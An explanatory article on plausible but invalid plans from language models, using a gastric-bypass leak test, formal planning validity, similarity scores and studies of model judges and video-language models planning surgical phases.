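# Plausible but invalid plans from language models

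## What makes a plan valid

A plan is an ordered list of steps for reaching a goal from a given starting state. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will write one for almost anything, such as a dinner, a delivery round, or the next stage of a surgical operation. Often the plan reads well but cannot work. It may lack a step that the others depend on, include a step from another part of the procedure, or put the right steps in the wrong order. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence much older than language models, has exact terms for these failures, which a short surgical procedure can illustrate.

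In a Roux-en-Y gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity, the surgeon separates a small pouch of stomach from the rest and joins it to the jejunum, part of the small intestine. A leaking join is dangerous, so surgeons test it during the operation. They pass a tube through the mouth into the pouch, clamp the bowel just beyond the join, inject dye through the tube and look for leaks. *Gastrojejunal Anastomotic Technique. Does It Matter?* describes injecting 100 to 150 ml of methylene blue with the bowel blocked, and waiting until the pouch visibly swells before inspecting the join. With the clamp on, the dye can leave the pouch only through a hole. Doing the same steps but injecting before clamping makes the test worthless, because the dye runs off down the bowel and the join may look dry even if it leaks.

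Leaks are common enough for this to matter. *Better Safe than Sorry* describes a dye test on a similar join, between the gullet and jejunum, after surgery for stomach cancer. The test showed a leak in 10 of 114 patients. Where the surgeons found a single leak, they added stitches and tested again.

### States, actions and goals

A state is a complete list of the facts relevant to the task that are true at one moment. Four facts are enough for the leak test: whether the tube is in the pouch, whether the clamp is on, whether dye fills the pouch under pressure, and whether someone has inspected the join while dye filled the pouch under pressure. An action changes the state. Its preconditions are the facts that must be true before anyone can perform it, and its effects are the facts that it makes true or false. The goal is a condition that the final state must meet, which in this test is that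 someone has inspected the join while dye filled the pouch.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, put all this into one definition, which follows the usual model of classical planning. A planning task is a tuple

Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, s₀ the initial state and G the set of goal states, to which s₀ does not belong. The remaining symbol, γ, is a partial function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. "Partial" means that for some pairs it returns nothing, and this is how preconditions enter the definition: an action a is applicable in a state s exactly when γ(s, a) has a value. Now take a plan ⟨a₁, …, a_T⟩ and compute s_t = γ(s_{t−1}, a_t) for each step in turn. The plan is executable if every action a_t is applicable in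 the state s_{t−1} that the earlier actions have produced. It is valid if, in addition, the last state s_T lies in G.

The correct leak test starts in s₀, where none of the four facts holds. Placing the tube gives s₁ and clamping gives s₂. The injection can then run because the tube is in place, and dye fills the pouch in s₃ because the clamp is on. Inspection gives s₄, a goal state. In the swapped version, the injection comes second. It is still applicable because the tube is in place, but the dye does not stay because the clamp is off. Clamping then gives s₃, the surgeon inspects a pouch with no pressure in it, and s₄ is not a goal state. The swapped plan is therefore executable but invalid. This is a latent failure, an error that stops no step from running but spoils the result or makes it unsafe.

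The same task could be modeled differently. If "the clamp is on" is a precondition of the injection, γ(s₁, inject) is undefined and the swapped plan cannot be executed. The plan is invalid under both models, but here it fails at the second step instead of at the end. If the task is modeled carelessly, the fault can go undetected. For example, if injecting simply makes "dye injected" true, inspecting makes "join inspected" true, and the goal consists of these two facts, the swapped plan passes the check. Validity is therefore relative to a model of the task, and a formal check catches only violations of the dependencies included in that model.

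### PDDL and validators

Planning researchers usually write their models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. Fox and Long (2011) explain in *PDDL2.1* that a planning problem has two parts. The domain description holds the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem description lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain can be used for any number of problems. Fox and Long also kept McDermott's maxim "physics, not advice", meaning that a domain description should cover how the world behaves and leave out hints on how to search for a plan. By that standard, the first model of the leak test is arguably the best of the three, because nothing physical prevents a surgeon from injecting too early.

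The standard toy example is Blocksworld, which consists of coloured blocks, a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. Its pick-up action has three preconditions: the block has nothing on top of it, it is on the table, and the hand is empty. After the action, the hand holds the block and all three of those facts are false.

A validator is a program that runs a plan against such a description and reports the first violation, regardless of how sensible the plan sounds. The best-known validator, VAL, first tries to execute the plan, checking the preconditions of each action. If the plan runs to its end, VAL compares the final state with the goal. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes this procedure. In *SCOPE* (2026), which wraps a validator of the same type, the error report contains the number of the failing action, the missing conditions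 and the unmet goals. For the swapped leak test, such a report would identify either the missing clamp at step two or an unmet goal after all four steps ran, depending on the domain model.

### How a language model writes a plan

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. From all the text so far it computes a probability for every possible next token; the system picks one, appends it, and repeats. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, used these probabilities to choose among several plans that a model had written for the same task. They kept the one with the highest average log probability,

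(1/n) Σ log p(x_j | x_1, …, x_{j−1}),

where x_1 to x_n are the tokens of the plan. The formula contains no state, no γ and no test of the goal. A model may well have picked up something about all three from its training text, and then its probabilities will reflect that. But nothing in the procedure itself keeps a plan with the dye before the clamp from scoring as high as the correct one.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before the plan, which lets them track the state step by step, detect that the clamp is still off, and change the order. This seems to help a great deal, but it does not turn the model into a validator, because the same token-by-token procedure produces both the reasoning and the plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, point out that planning with a language model guarantees neither that the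 plans are valid nor that the model will find a plan wherever one exists, so they ran every plan through VAL.

### The rules of a surgical protocol

In surgery even a valid plan may be unacceptable, because the team also has to keep to a protocol, a procedure with its own rules on required steps, permitted steps and order. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Similarity*, turned such rules into an explicit test for plans. They distinguish four kinds, and use the leak test as their worked case:

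- Required steps are those without which the phase cannot achieve its purpose: placing the tube, clamping the jejunum, injecting the dye and assessing the join by eye. A plan that lacks one of them contains an omission.
- Allowed steps may occur as well. For the leak test they include placing a retractor, stopping a bleed, and rinsing and suctioning. Any step outside both lists is an intrusion, for example opening the jejunum, which belongs to the phase in which the surgeon makes the join.
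- Dependencies fix the order of the core steps. The first clamping must come before the dye, and the visual assessment after it.
- Prohibited orderings restrict when steps may appear. Stopping a bleed and rinsing may happen only once clamping has begun, and after the last visual assessment none of the core test steps may return.

A sequence passes only if it satisfies every rule of its phase. One violation is enough to fail it.

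The rules are based on MultiBypass140, a collection of 140 filmed gastric bypass operations. Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in multi-centric generalization*, assembled it from 70 videos from Strasbourg and 70 from Bern. Two surgeons with more than ten years of practice labelled every video with phases and steps. A phase is a stage of the operation with its own goal, such as the leak test, and a step is a single action within a phase. Li and colleagues count 11 phases and 45 steps. The original scheme has 12 phases and 46 steps because it includes a catch-all phase called "other intervention" and an empty "null step".

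The labels are fairly reliable. In *Proposal and multicentric validation of a laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass surgery ontology* (Lavanchy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), two surgeons labeled the same twenty videos. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.96 for phases and 0.81 for steps.

Two experienced bypass surgeons turned the labels into rules by writing out the orderings and exclusions that the labelling scheme already implied. They left out anything disputed or specific to one hospital. Li and colleagues call the resulting rules a safety floor. A plan that breaks any rule falls below the floor, but a plan that follows them all may still be slow, repetitive or worse than another plan.

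It is unclear how much these minimum requirements protect patients. Lavanchy and colleagues designed their scheme to describe operations, which they distinguished from technical standardisation in the 2022 paper. Some of the rules derived from it clearly matter clinically, especially the one about clamp and dye. The ban on stopping a bleed before clamping looks more like a convention about where one phase ends and the next begins, since it is hard to see how breaking it would harm the patient. The rules on allowed steps would also reject a leak-test plan that included extra stitches, because reinforcing the join belongs to an earlier phase. Yet a surgeon who finds a leak is right to add stitches and repeat the test, as the surgeons in *Better Safe than Sorry* did.

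### Four properties that come apart

A plan can be executable, reach its goal, follow a protocol and resemble a recorded example. These four properties are easy to confuse because an ordinary, competent leak test has all of them, but other sequences have only some. In the table, the recorded example is the plain sequence in the first row, and the rules are the ones Li and colleagues give for this phase.

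| Sequence | Executable | Reaches the goal | Keeps the printed rules | Resembles the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tube, clamp, dye, inspect | yes | yes | yes | identical |
| tube, dye, clamp, inspect | yes | no | no | same steps, one swap |
| tube, stop bleeding, clamp, dye, inspect | yes | yes | no | one step added |
| clamp, retractor, tube, rinse, dye, stop bleeding, inspect | yes | yes | yes | loosely |
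| clamp, dye, tube, inspect | no | no | yes | same steps, one moved |

The swapped test in the second row is executable but does not reach its goal. It also stays close to the record while breaking the protocol, which can mislead language models as well as inattentive readers. When Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT a sequence with this fault, it judged the plan correct, saying that all the required steps were present.

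In the third row, the join is tested properly, and the only violation is attending to a bleed too early. Real surgeons also sometimes reach the goal while breaking protocol, and the rules they break can be more important. Li and colleagues cite gallbladder removal, in which surgeons are supposed to verify certain features of the anatomy before they divide the duct. The profession widely endorses this check, but studies find that many surgeons do not perform it.

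The long sequence in the fourth row follows every rule but looks little like the record. Variation on this scale is normal. In the videos from the 2022 study, surgeons divided the omentum, the apron of fat that hangs over the bowel, in 95% of operations in Strasbourg and 36% in Bern. They closed the Petersen space, a gap behind the rerouted bowel, in 98% of operations in Strasbourg and 16% in Bern. If a single Strasbourg video were the standard, most of the Bern operations would count as faulty. A completed operation is not necessarily a model performance, either. *Analyzing the impact of surgical technique on intraoperative adverse events* reviewed the same 140 recordings and graded mishaps such as bleeding, burns and incomplete closure of a join.

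The plan in the last row contains all four required steps and satisfies the printed dependencies, with the clamp before the dye and the inspection after it. Nobody can carry it out, though, because the dye has to go in through a tube that is not yet in place. Li and colleagues give those dependencies as examples, so their full rule set may well specify when the tube must be inserted. Still, a list of rules about content and order is not a model of preconditions, and a plan can satisfy every rule but be unworkable because it violates a precondition the rules' writers thought too obvious to include.

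### The first tests of model-written plans

Researchers began to check language models' plans against explicit rules in 2022. In January of that year, Huang and colleagues asked several models for plans for 88 household tasks and tested the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated home. They measured executability separately from correctness because a plan can be executable but do little to accomplish the task, such as one that has someone wander around the house. Human annotators judged 78% of the plans from GPT-3, the largest model tested, to be correct, compared with 70% of plans written by people, who had to use a restricted vocabulary. Only 8% of GPT-3's plans were executable. Part of this gap comes from wording, because the simulator rejected phrases it could not parse as well as plans that violated a precondition, for example by taking milk from a closed fridge.

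*Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), from Arizona State University, removed much of that ambiguity. It stated every permitted action and its preconditions in the prompt, added a worked example, and checked the answers mechanically. GPT-3 solved 3 of 500 Blocksworld problems. In a related test, all the blocks started on the table, and the goal was a list of pairs such as red on blue, blue on silver, and black on red. GPT-3 followed the list in order, picking up red, stacking it on blue, and then picking up blue to stack it on silver. Each step corresponds to part of the goal, but the third is invalid because red is now on top of blue.

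In 2023 most of the same group repeated the exercise with newer models. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, reports that about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, the best model they tried, were valid on average across their domains. On ordinary Blocksworld the figure was about 35%, whereas 39 of 50 human volunteers (78%) produced a valid plan for a problem from the same set. Even when the researchers ignored all preconditions and all the facts that an action makes false, about 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans missed the goal, so violated preconditions cannot have been the only problem. When GPT-4 received VAL's error reports for up to 15 rounds, it repaired 41 of 50 Blocksworld plans that had failed at first.

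Valmeekam and colleagues explain these results by splitting planning into two jobs. The first is knowing which actions exist and what they do, and a model trained on the web has broad knowledge of this kind. The second is arranging the actions so that each one's preconditions are met and none undoes the work of another. The models of 2023 were poor at this second job. For a wedding or a recipe, it is often trivial, or the standard of correctness is very loose. Readers also tend to assume a plausible plan is valid when no person or machine is about to execute it.

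The most capable models have since improved greatly. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly generated tasks, while the best classical planner in the comparison solved 234. Many of these tasks were far larger than those of 2023.

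## How invalid plans pass as good ones

A validator such as VAL needs a formal model of the task, and nobody has written one for selling a flat, baking a cake or performing most operations. Researchers score plans for such tasks by comparing each plan with an example or by asking a person or another language model to read it, and a plan that does not work can score well under either method.

### Semantic plausibility

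Semantic plausibility is how well the steps of a plan fit the topic and one another in meaning, whether or not they work. A reader can judge it from the wording alone, without tracking what each step changes. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) gives the example of a model's plan for selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. The seller has a notary draft a notification, posts it to the co-owners, has the sale agreement drawn up, signs it and collects the final papers. Every step belongs in such a sale, but the co-owners have 30 days to say whether they want the share themselves, and the plan completes the transfer without waiting. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu et al., 2026) gives a simpler example, a recipe for turning all-purpose flour into cake flour that has the cook sift the flour repeatedly but leaves out the cornstarch.

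When a plan omits a step, nothing on the page looks wrong. An order error is even harder to see in the wording, because moving a step changes no words. A check based only on which steps are present gives the same result for a correct plan and any reordering of it. The four steps of the leak test can be arranged in 24 orders, but only two work, because the dye has to come third and the inspection last, while the tube and the clamp can go in either order.

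In Blocksworld, resemblance and validity can be compared exactly. Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, scored model-written plans for similarity to an optimal plan and separately checked them with the plan validator VAL. In their worked example, the optimal plan begins by taking block b off block c. The model's plan begins by taking a off c, which is impossible because a is not on c. Swapping a and b throughout and deleting two superfluous actions turns the model's plan into the optimal one, so it has the right structure for a different arrangement of blocks. Across all their experiments, only the first 2.65 actions of a model's plan were executable on average, while a classical planner's plans averaged 8.4 actions.

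### Three similarity scores

Researchers have mostly scored surgical plans against a recording of one real operation. *SAP-Bench* (2025), for instance, counts a predicted next action as correct only if it matches the surgeon's next action in the recording. A looser variant also accepts the action the surgeon took after that. Three scores are common for longer sequences.

Normalised edit distance starts from the smallest number d of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. In its simple form, expressed as a similarity, it is

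1 − d / (length of the longer sequence).

The Jaccard index divides the number of distinct steps that the two sequences share by the number that occur in either. In its plain form, it ignores order. Relative order accuracy is the share of pairs of steps found in both sequences that appear in the same order in each. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and Li and colleagues count a plan as accepted at 0.7 or above.

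Their step list for making the stomach pouch can serve as an 11-step reference: dissect the fat pad, dissect along the lesser curve of the stomach, staple horizontally, dissect behind the stomach, staple vertically, reinforce the staple line on the remnant, reinforce the staple line on the pouch, open the pouch, place a tube, stop any bleeding, rinse and suction. The dissection behind the stomach makes the tunnel for the stapler, so a plan that swaps this step with the vertical stapling has the surgeon stapling before the tunnel exists. The plan still passes, because only two positions differ from the reference, so d is 2 and the edit similarity is 1 − 2/11, or about 0.82.

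Suppose another plan keeps the right order but leaves out five steps that this patient does not need: both reinforcements, the bleeding, the rinsing, and the tube, which the team had already placed during preparation. The edit similarity is 1 − 5/11, or about 0.55, and the plan fails. Marzal and Vidal's original definition of the score divides by the number of editing operations, counting each unchanged step as one. It gives 0.83 for the previous plan and 0.55 for this one, so neither verdict changes.

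| Plan compared with its reference | Does it work? | Edit similarity | Jaccard index | Relative order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouch, stapling before the tunnel | no | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Pouch, five unneeded steps left out | yes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Leak test, dye before clamp | no | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Leak test with retractor, bleeding control and rinsing added | yes | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

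Changing the edit-similarity threshold does not help, because any threshold low enough to accept the shortened pouch plan also accepts the one with the missing tunnel. Relative order accuracy ranks the working plans higher here, but only slightly in the pouch example, where at least 17 of the 55 pairs would have to be out of order for a plan to score below 0.7. It also cannot detect omissions, since it is computed only from steps that both sequences contain.

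Edit similarity also treats the same mistake differently in short and long plans. Swapping two neighbouring steps always counts as two edits, so a six-step plan with one swap fails and a seven-step plan passes. Rahmani and colleagues found this effect when they asked models to restore the shuffled steps of everyday how-to procedures. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the exact order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Its average edit similarity fell much less, from 86.8 to 76.6 on a scale of 100. Some of the deviations are harmless, because many everyday steps can be done in a different order, but the score does not show which ones.

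### A test on 390 surgical sequences

To find out how often such verdicts are wrong, Li and colleagues built a set of step sequences of known validity, each from one phase of the gastric bypass. Surgeons used the protocol rules to sort the sequences into 191 valid ones, including legitimate variations, and 199 invalid ones. The rules include 50 dependencies and prohibitions on order. Each invalid sequence contains an order error, a content error (an omission or an intrusion), or both. The reported percentages are consistent with 71 sequences with only order errors, 68 with only content errors and 60 with both.

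The similarity scores measured how closely each sequence matched the core steps of its phase in standard order. The researchers also asked four language models, three general ones and the medical model HuluMed, whether each sequence could achieve the goal of its phase.

| Method | Valid plans accepted | Order errors caught | Content errors caught | Both kinds caught | All invalid plans caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
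| Edit similarity | 18.8% | 87.3% | 86.8% | 96.7% | 89.9% |
| Jaccard index | 40.3% | 46.5% | 85.3% | 85.0% | 71.4% |
| Relative order | 93.2% | 11.3% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 99.5% | 11.3% | 85.3% | 98.3% | 63.8% |
| GPT 5.2 | 97.4% | 18.3% | 97.1% | 100% | 69.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 61.8% | 80.3% | 97.1% | 100% | 92.0% |
| HuluMed | 99.0% | 8.5% | 58.8% | 75.0% | 45.7% |

Edit similarity caught most invalid plans because it rejected most plans of any kind, passing only 18.8% of valid plans and 10.1% of invalid ones. Relative order accuracy accepted most plans, including 93.2% of valid ones and 82.9% of invalid ones. The Jaccard index passed plans with an order error more often (53.5%) than valid plans (40.3%).

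The choice of reference explains much of this. The reference contains only core steps, so every legitimate addition lowers the similarity. Adding two steps to the four-step leak test lowers its edit similarity to 0.67, below the threshold. Edit similarity also caught most order errors here because the references are short, though it misses a swap in an 11-step plan. Li and colleagues are right that these scores cannot replace a validity check, but the exact figures depend on their reference and threshold.

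The model judges did much better overall than the similarity scores. GPT 5.2 accepted 97.4% of valid plans and 30.2% of invalid ones, a gap of 67 points, compared with about 10 for each similarity score. But the judges did poorly on pure order errors. Of the 71 in the test, Gemini 3 caught roughly 8 and GPT 5.2 caught 13.

Claude 4.5 rejected 38.2% of the valid plans and 80.3% of the plans with an order error. Indiscriminate rejection doesn't explain this difference, since a judge that rejected 38.2% of all plans at random would catch only 38.2% of the order errors. Measured by the gap between the two rates, Claude was by far the best judge of order, at 42 points, compared with 16 for GPT 5.2, 11 for Gemini 3 and 7.5 for HuluMed.

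### The instructions to the judges

Li and colleagues sum up the judges' behaviour as "semantics over structure". In their reading, the models have enough medical knowledge to recognise that making a stomach pouch requires stapling, but they give more weight to whether all the steps are present than to their order. GPT 5.2's approval of the swapped leak test fits this explanation well.

The judge's prompt, in the paper's appendix, suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result. It lists the allowed steps for each phase, marks the mandatory ones, and instructs the judge to answer "No" immediately if a mandatory step is missing or a step belongs only to another phase. The judge can therefore find a content error by comparing names, without any surgical knowledge. The prompt does not include the ordering rules. It states this, instructs the judge to rely on general surgical reasoning,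 and allows it to reject an order only if that order makes the goal of the phase "IMPOSSIBLE". It also warns against rejecting unusual sequences or considering debatable questions of order.

Li and colleagues then marked the answers by their own, stricter rules. A judge that follows the prompt should accept a leak test in which the surgeon stops a bleed before clamping, but under these rules accepting it is a mistake. The published accuracies group all order errors together, so readers cannot tell from them how many of the 71 were harmless like this one and how many defeated the goal.

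The instructions cannot explain every missed error, however. Putting the dye before the clamp does defeat the goal, so GPT 5.2 should have rejected that plan under the prompt it was given. The prompt also hinted at the right order, since its summary of the leak test starts with clamping and ends with assessing. Claude 4.5 caught most order errors with the same prompt, although it also rejected many valid plans, which suggests that it applied a stricter standard than the prompt asked for. Providing lists does not guarantee that a model will catch errors either, since HuluMed had them and still missed four in ten content errors.

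The experiment shows that most of these judges approve plans with order errors under lenient instructions. It does not show that they prefer meaning to structure, because the judges had the rules about content but lacked the rules about order.

### Judges with and without the rules

Language models can fail to notice what is missing unless they work from a list. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes that AI systems draft from conversations between doctor and patient. The judges read the transcript and the note, and were measured on how often they scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with 0.5 being chance. Eight judge designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not produce usable detection of omissions,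 but listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note did.

The surgical prompt does something similar with its mandatory steps, so the good results on content errors probably owe a lot to the lists. Notes differ from plans, though, and a missing staple line is probably easier to notice than one missing fact from a long consultation.

In a test from classical planning, by contrast, the judge did have the rules on order. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) gave models plans from PlanBench, a collection of planning tasks by the Arizona State group, along with a description of what each action requires and changes. GPT-5 judged 99.59% of the plans correctly, even at low reasoning effort. The older GPT-4o judged 80.37% correctly and mostly erred by rejecting valid plans, the reverse of what GPT 5.2 did in the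 surgical test. When GPT-5 instead translated each plan into a formal model for a checking program, 6.87% of the cases yielded no verdict, and accuracy on the rest fell to 95.89%.

These correct verdicts are the strongest evidence against the idea that models generally can't track the order of steps, since reaching them requires following the dependencies between steps. But PlanBench tasks are small and artificial, and their descriptions contain everything that matters, whereas a surgeon's knowledge of why the clamp comes first is mostly unwritten.

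*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as judges on 100 recorded sessions in which people steered a simulated robot through household chores, often clumsily. Given a short set of common-sense criteria in plain language, the models found 68% to 80% of the faulty or missing actions in a single pass, and 85% to 100% of the errors they flagged were real. A simple rule-based program found 22%. The models detected some ordering errors, such as switching a microwave off before switching it on, but tended to miss problems involving actions far apart in the sequence, such as picking up an object long before using it.

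The information a judge receives matters as much as its instructions. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs of AI agents working with simulated patient records and made copies with a single fault each. In 38 copies, the fault was a missing laboratory check that should have come before an order. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38. Six model judges that read the full run caught 95% of these faults on average. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and did no better than chance on faults that left the answer unchanged.

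Ghafouri's results also show that a judge's verdict does not always reflect what it noticed. The hardest faults were misreported values, such as a laboratory result that differed from the record. In a review of 40 verdicts that passed such runs, nine explanations mentioned the contradiction but still called the run safe. The surgical judges may also have noticed some order errors and accepted them, following their instructions. None of Ghafouri's eight fault types is a pure reordering, so the study does not show how well judges handle order.

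Language models agree with people fairly well about whether a plan is faulty when they have a correct procedure to compare it with. Chang and colleagues asked five models whether how-to instructions contained a "critical failure", a fault bad enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. The models agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76.5% to 83.0% of 200 examples. GPT-5 reached 85.5% in a similar test by Rahmani and colleagues, with nearly equal accuracy on faulty and acceptable plans. These figures combine omissions, intrusions and order errors. The annotators also judged the plans from the text, so they may have missed some of the same faults as the models.

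### A fairer test

A better version of the surgical experiment would vary the two kinds of rules independently. Judges would get the step lists, the ordering rules, both or neither. If models favour meaning over structure, they should miss more order errors than content errors whether they have both sets of rules or neither. If they instead miss more of whichever kind of error they lack the rules for, the prompt produced the difference.

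The prompt would also have to state the standard by which the researchers mark the answers. Orders that defeat the goal, like dye before clamp, need a category separate from those that only break a convention. Ghafouri's design supplies the rest. Each invalid plan would have a valid twin that differs from it in a single fault, and the measure would be

Δ = P(judge rejects the invalid plan) − P(judge rejects its twin),

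which gives no credit to a judge for rejecting everything. Harmless reorderings, such as clamping before placing the tube, would show whether a judge reacts to broken dependencies or to any departure from the usual order.

Judging by GPT-5's score on PlanBench, current models would probably do well if given all the rules. The condition with neither lists nor ordering rules is closer to ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot to check a plan rarely supply either.

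## The surgical planning experiment and its argument

Li and colleagues also had language models write surgical plans, and their diagnosis comes from this experiment. They write that without explicit guidance, models "default to semantic proximity rather than procedural logic", meaning that a model picks steps close in meaning to the task, whether or not the procedure calls for them. They also call the models' planning space under-constrained. The planning space is the set of step sequences a model could output, given its instructions and output format, and it is under-constrained when the protocol forbids many of them.

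The measured effects are large, but most of them could be explained at least as well by the models not knowing where one particular labelling scheme puts the boundaries between phases. Whether a plan passes depends on those boundaries, and the models weren't given them in three of the five conditions.

### The tasks

Li and colleagues cut the 140 filmed bypass operations into 5,032 clips, each showing a single step and lasting up to ten minutes. They gave the clips to open video-language models with about 7 or 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, VideoLLaMA3 and LLaVA-NeXT-Video are general models, while HuluMed and Lingshu specialise in medicine. None received worked examples or extra training for the task.

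In the basic task, a model got a clip, the name of the current phase, the steps the surgeon had already completed, and a numbered menu of all phase and step names. It had to identify the step in the clip, list the steps still needed to finish the phase, name the phase that should come next, and write a sequence of steps for that phase. The second task still included the video and differed only in that the prompt also named the current step. This was meant to separate planning from perception.

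The third task added written knowledge to the second, in three versions. One version, about 400 tokens long, listed the steps that belong to each phase, which Li and colleagues call structural knowledge. Another, about 900 tokens long, described every phase and step in one line each, which they call semantic knowledge. For clamping, for instance, they explain that the clamp goes below the join to isolate it. The last version had both the lists and the descriptions.

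### What the two scores count

A program checked every sequence against the protocol rules, and the score is the percentage of sequences without a violation. For the current phase, the program joined the surgeon's completed steps, the current step and the model's remaining steps, then checked the combined sequence. For the next phase, it checked only the sequence the model wrote.

Much of a current-phase plan is therefore the surgeon's work. At the last clip of a phase, a model can pass by adding nothing. According to Lavanchy and colleagues, an average operation has 10 phases in Strasbourg and 8 in Bern, which works out at about four clips per phase. A program that always declared the phase finished might then pass about a quarter of the time, provided the surgeons had followed the rules. If a surgeon had already broken one, no continuation could pass. Li and colleagues stress that recorded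 operations can violate the protocol, but their tables do not score the surgeons' sequences, so the highest attainable score is unknown.

The next-phase score has a different weakness. Because surgeons do not always take the phases in the same order, the scoring program applied the rules of whichever phase the model named, without checking whether that phase was a sensible choice. A model that ignored the video and always answered with the leak test and the steps "tube, clamp, dye, inspect" would score 100%. The score measures whether a model can write an acceptable sequence for a phase of its choosing, and phases differ greatly in difficulty. Closing the Petersen space takes two steps, while the phase that joins the two limbs of the small intestine has seven steps of its own, besides stopping bleeding and rinsing.

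### Results

Each pair of percentages in the table gives the current-phase score, then the next-phase score. The second column shows how often the model identified the step in the clip during the basic task.

| Model | Step identified | Basic task | Step given | Lists added | Descriptions added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuluMed 7B | 23.5 | 10.3 / 2.9 | 27.9 / 2.7 | 42.8 / 51.2 | 26.8 / 7.7 | 36.2 / 41.7 |
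| Lingshu 7B | 26.1 | 7.4 / 1.0 | 22.3 / 4.5 | 46.1 / 62.6 | 18.5 / 0.9 | 34.6 / 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.7 | 2.9 / 2.4 | 13.7 / 2.9 | 63.0 / 64.3 | 14.0 / 11.5 | 55.0 / 60.8 |
| VideoLLaMA3 7B | 14.4 | 8.8 / 1.4 | 22.5 / 1.5 | 43.0 / 38.0 | 26.9 / 5.5 | 38.6 / 53.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 2.8 | 1.3 / 0.1 | 20.5 / 0.1 | 23.4 / 22.9 | 14.1 / 0.1 | 19.7 / 21.3 |
| HuluMed 32B | 34.0 | 23.8 / 45.6 | 40.2 / 31.0 | 66.0 / 49.2 | 46.5 / 26.7 | 67.6 / 76.5 |
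| Lingshu 32B | 39.4 | 31.1 / 46.5 | 51.1 / 40.7 | 71.1 / 70.5 | 49.7 / 52.8 | 70.3 / 82.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 31.4 | 20.9 / 31.8 | 48.6 / 29.4 | 73.0 / 68.7 | 44.8 / 56.7 | 69.1 / 89.2 |

Naming the current step raised every model's current-phase score by 11 to 28 percentage points. The best model, Lingshu 32B, still completed the phase correctly in only 51.1% of cases. The small models in the table scored between 13.7% and 27.9%, about what the program that adds nothing might achieve. Their next-phase scores hardly changed and stayed below 5%.

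The lists had by far the most consistent effect, raising both scores for all eight models. Adding them, about 400 tokens of text, raised Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score on the next phase from 2.9% to 64.3%, higher than any 32B model scored without them.

Descriptions alone gave mixed results. On the current phase, five of the eight models did slightly worse than with no added knowledge. On the next phase, Qwen 32B rose from 29.4% to 56.7% and Lingshu 32B gained 12 points, but HuluMed 32B lost four. Adding descriptions to the lists raised all three large models' next-phase scores by 12 to 27 points and changed their current-phase scores by less than four. Most small models did worse with both than with the lists alone.

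Li and colleagues' summary makes these results sound more consistent than they are. They write that combining both kinds of knowledge consistently hurt the small models on the next phase, but VideoLLaMA3 rose from 38.0% to 53.8%. Larger models were also not always better. With the lists, HuluMed scored 51.2% on the next phase at 7B and 49.2% at 32B. Li and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in January 2026 under the title *SurgGoal*. Its abstract says that semantic guidance helps larger models only in combination with structure, but two of the three large models gained from descriptions alone.

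The strangest result is that telling the models the current step lowered the next-phase score of all three large models. HuluMed 32B fell from 45.6% to 31.0%. Correct information should not make a model worse at planning the next phase. Perhaps it changed which phase the models named, in which case the two scores compare plans for different phases. Readers cannot check this because the tables pool all phases.

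### The errors and the argument from them

A clinician-led review found two common mistakes in the basic task. Models mistook long stretches of exploration, such as pulling tissue aside to find a vessel, for a definite surgical step. They also often took a repeated step as a sign that the phase was over, although surgeons may staple, dissect and stop bleeding several times while making the stomach pouch. Both mistakes led to plans that left out necessary steps.

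Models still omitted steps both when the prompt named the current step and when descriptions were the only added knowledge. For example, after the Petersen space was closed, models correctly named the lower join as the next phase. This join connects the biliary limb, the part of the bowel that carries digestive juices, to the alimentary limb, which carries food. But the plans lacked essential steps such as opening the biliary limb or measuring the alimentary limb. Li and colleagues conclude that rich descriptions encourage a plausible narrative instead of a complete procedure.

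The other common error was an intrusion, a step from a different phase of the operation. In the main example, a plan combined exposing and cutting the omentum with measuring the biliary limb and opening the jejunum, two steps from the phase in which the surgeon joins the pouch to the bowel. The lists made these errors less common.

The argument from these findings to the diagnosis runs roughly as follows:

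1. In the second task the models knew the current step, so faulty perception does not explain their failures.
2. Their scores nevertheless stayed low.
3. The faulty plans contained steps close in meaning to the task.
4. Lists of the steps in each phase raised the scores, whereas descriptions alone did not do so reliably.
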